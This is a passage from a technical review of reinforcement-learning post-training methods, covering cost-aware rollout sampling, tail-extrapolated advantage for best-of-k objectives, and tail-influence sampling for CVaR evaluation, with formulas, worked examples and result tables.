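After the rollouts have been generated, the trainer can still reduce the compute used for training. In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) sample the rollouts to train on with unequal probabilities. Let Gᵢ be the size of rollout i's gradient, cᵢ its length in tokens and pᵢ the probability of choosing it. The number of updates needed grows with the sum of Gᵢ²/pᵢ, and the average compute per update grows with the sum of pᵢcᵢ. Total training compute therefore grows with the product of the two sums, which is smallest when pᵢ is proportional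 to Gᵢ/√cᵢ.

Mohri and colleagues use the absolute advantage in place of Gᵢ, since the two are closely correlated, and weight each chosen rollout by 1/pᵢ to correct for the selection. If two rollouts have the same advantage but one is four times as long, the trainer chooses the long one half as often and gives it twice the weight. The trainer never chooses a rollout with zero advantage, so the method works with a tail objective without modification.

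On past AIME problems, it matched GRPO's best accuracy with 28% fewer training tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 51% fewer for an 8-billion-parameter model. If generation takes 85% of each step, as in Zhao and colleagues' timings, cutting the other 15% by 51% shortens the step by only about 8%. Mohri and colleagues also saw signs that training needs fewer steps, which would reduce the amount of generation.

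Policy optimization with down-sampling, a 2025 method that Mohri and colleagues mention, also trains on a subset of the generated answers. Without correction weights, the choice of subset can change the objective. Suppose 4 of a prompt's 64 answers are correct. If the trainer keeps those 4 and 4 wrong ones, then recalculates the mean reward, the expected gradient for that prompt becomes 4.3 times as long. If 32 answers are correct, keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This selection therefore gives more weight to prompts with very high or very low success rates, even when its only purpose is to save time.

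### Extrapolating the upper tail

*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) introduces tail-extrapolated advantage (TEA), a method that reduces the number of rollouts a best-of-k objective needs. TEA measures the good answers in a small group and infers from them how good the best answer in a much larger group would be.

The inference rests on an assumption about the shape of the reward distribution. For each prompt, the upper 2α of rewards must follow the tail of a normal distribution. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the best fraction α then determine the rest of the tail, and

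best-of-k ≈ μ + cσ,

where c depends only on k and α. For α = 25% and k = 128, c is about 2.7. If the assumption holds, the error of this formula is at most a constant times (1 − 2α)^k, which is negligible at k = 128.

Suppose the four highest rewards in a group of 16 are 5, 6, 7 and 10. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so the estimated best-of-128 reward is about 12, higher than any reward in the group.

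Differentiating the formula gives each rollout in the top fraction the weight

(1/α) [(R − q) + (c/2σ)((R − μ)² − (q − μ)²)],

where q is the lowest reward in that fraction. The first term is the familiar distance from the cutoff, and the second favours a wider spread. In the example, the rewards of 10, 7, 6 and 5 get weights of 34, −3.5, −4.6 and 0. The good but not outstanding answers have negative weights because making them less probable widens the spread.

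In training, Li and colleagues set negative weights to zero and then subtract the group mean. Only the rollout with a reward of 10 keeps a positive advantage. If rewards are normally distributed, about 4 rollouts in a group of 64 keep a positive advantage. TEA therefore needs fewer rollouts than best-of-128 normally would, but a few of them still supply most of the training signal.

Li and colleagues prove that, for a large enough group of N rollouts, the bias of the gradient estimate is at most C√(ln k)/N and its variance is at most C(ln k)/N. Raising k from 128 to 512 increases the variance bound by only 29%. C is unspecified, and the proof covers the method before negative weights are set to zero, so it doesn't apply to the version used in training.

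A second version, Prefix-TEA, combines estimates from the first 40, 48, 56 and all 64 rollouts, with weights that cancel the part of the bias proportional to 1/N. The remaining bias shrinks as 1/N². But in a simulation with 256 rollouts per prompt, Prefix-TEA's variance was almost 50 times TEA's, and it was more accurate overall than TEA only when a batch contained thousands of prompts.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to follow instructions, with 64 rollouts per prompt and k = 128. The table gives reward-model scores on 250 held-out prompts.

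| Training method | One answer | Best of 128 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | −1.13 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| GRPO | 0.45 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| Best minus second best | −1.45 | 12.51 | 13.54 |
| Prefix-TEA | 0.40 | 13.59 | 14.55 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

TEA's headline gain of 1.57 points at best-of-128 is relative to the baseline in the first row. Its gain over standard GRPO is 0.59 points, so ordinary normalisation accounts for more than half of the headline gain. When another language model compared the selected answers, it preferred TEA's to standard GRPO's on 136 of 250 prompts, which could easily be chance.

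The case for small groups is stronger. TEA scored 15.2 on best-of-512 with 16 rollouts per prompt, while GRPO without the division scored 14.2 with 64. Li and colleagues also compared each method's gradient with the best-of-128 gradient calculated from 512 stored answers per prompt. With 16 rollouts, the cosine similarity was 0.50 for TEA, 0.44 for best minus second best and 0.15 for GRPO without the division.

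Extrapolating further by setting k to 512 in the formula reduced the gain in best-of-512 over undivided GRPO from 1.5 points to 0.5, even though the bounds barely change.

### When the tail isn't normal

To check their assumption, Li and colleagues compared the quantiles of each prompt's rewards with those of a normal distribution, from the 80th to the 99th percentile. A straight line fitted well, with a median R² of 0.98. But rewards from an exponential distribution, which has a much heavier tail, would give an R² of about 0.99. The best of 128 answers also lies above the 99th percentile, outside the range they checked, 72% of the time.

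The next table applies the formula to four distributions, assuming unlimited rollouts for measuring μ and σ.

| Reward distribution | TEA's estimate of best-of-128 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.08 | 5.43 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Right or wrong, 10% correct | 1.72 | 1.00 |

The formula does fairly well on the exponential distribution, but its estimates can exceed the maximum reward when there is one. In the last row, it estimates a probability of 1.72. The gradient is also wrong there, because Pass@128 is already almost 1 and gives the prompt a weight of about 0.0002, while differentiating TEA's estimate gives about 6. Li and colleagues leave right-or-wrong rewards to future work.

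Rare breakthroughs cause a different problem. If 1% of answers use a far better method than the rest, most groups of 16 contain none of them. In those groups, TEA would extrapolate from the spread of the ordinary answers, which contains no information about the better method.

### The same budget problem in evaluation

Measuring the tail of a trained model's outcomes also takes a lot of compute, because most complete runs end outside the tail. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) consider processes whose steps an evaluator can sample separately. For example, the evaluator can give a model a chosen draft answer to review, without waiting for the model to write it.

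Let σ_g be the standard deviation of the effect that one sample of step g has on the CVaR estimate, and w_g the share of n samples given to that step. The mean squared error is then approximately

(1/n) Σ σ_g²/w_g.

The error is lowest when each step's share of the samples is proportional to its σ_g. If only one of ten steps affects the tail, giving that step nearly all the samples cuts the error to about a tenth of what it would be with equal shares.

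The evaluator doesn't know each step's influence in advance, so tail-influence sampling estimates it from a pilot sample and then uses the estimates to allocate fresh samples. In CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff, its error was 76% lower than with complete rollouts for the same number of steps. But when ten steps mattered equally, its error was 4.3 to 5.4 times the error from dividing samples equally among them. The pilot uses part of the budget, and if it misses a rare outcome, the step responsible gets too few samples.

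Bourigault and colleagues also used stored response distributions, instead of live calls, to test language models that answer a question and then review their answer several times. With six calls per question, the basic method did worse than equal shares for two of six models. Averaging its shares with each step's estimated frequency reduced the error to 6–9% of the equal-share error for all six. When Phi-4-mini did six-call reviews of financial calculations, this version had 29–64% of the error of complete rollouts.

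Targeting the tail has no advantage when failures are rarer than α and all other runs earn the maximum reward. In that case, as in training, CVaR rises and falls with the mean, so the same allocation is best for both, and it is easier to learn by targeting the mean. On the financial reviews, where failures were often this rare, allocating by influence on the mean worked at least as well as targeting the tail.
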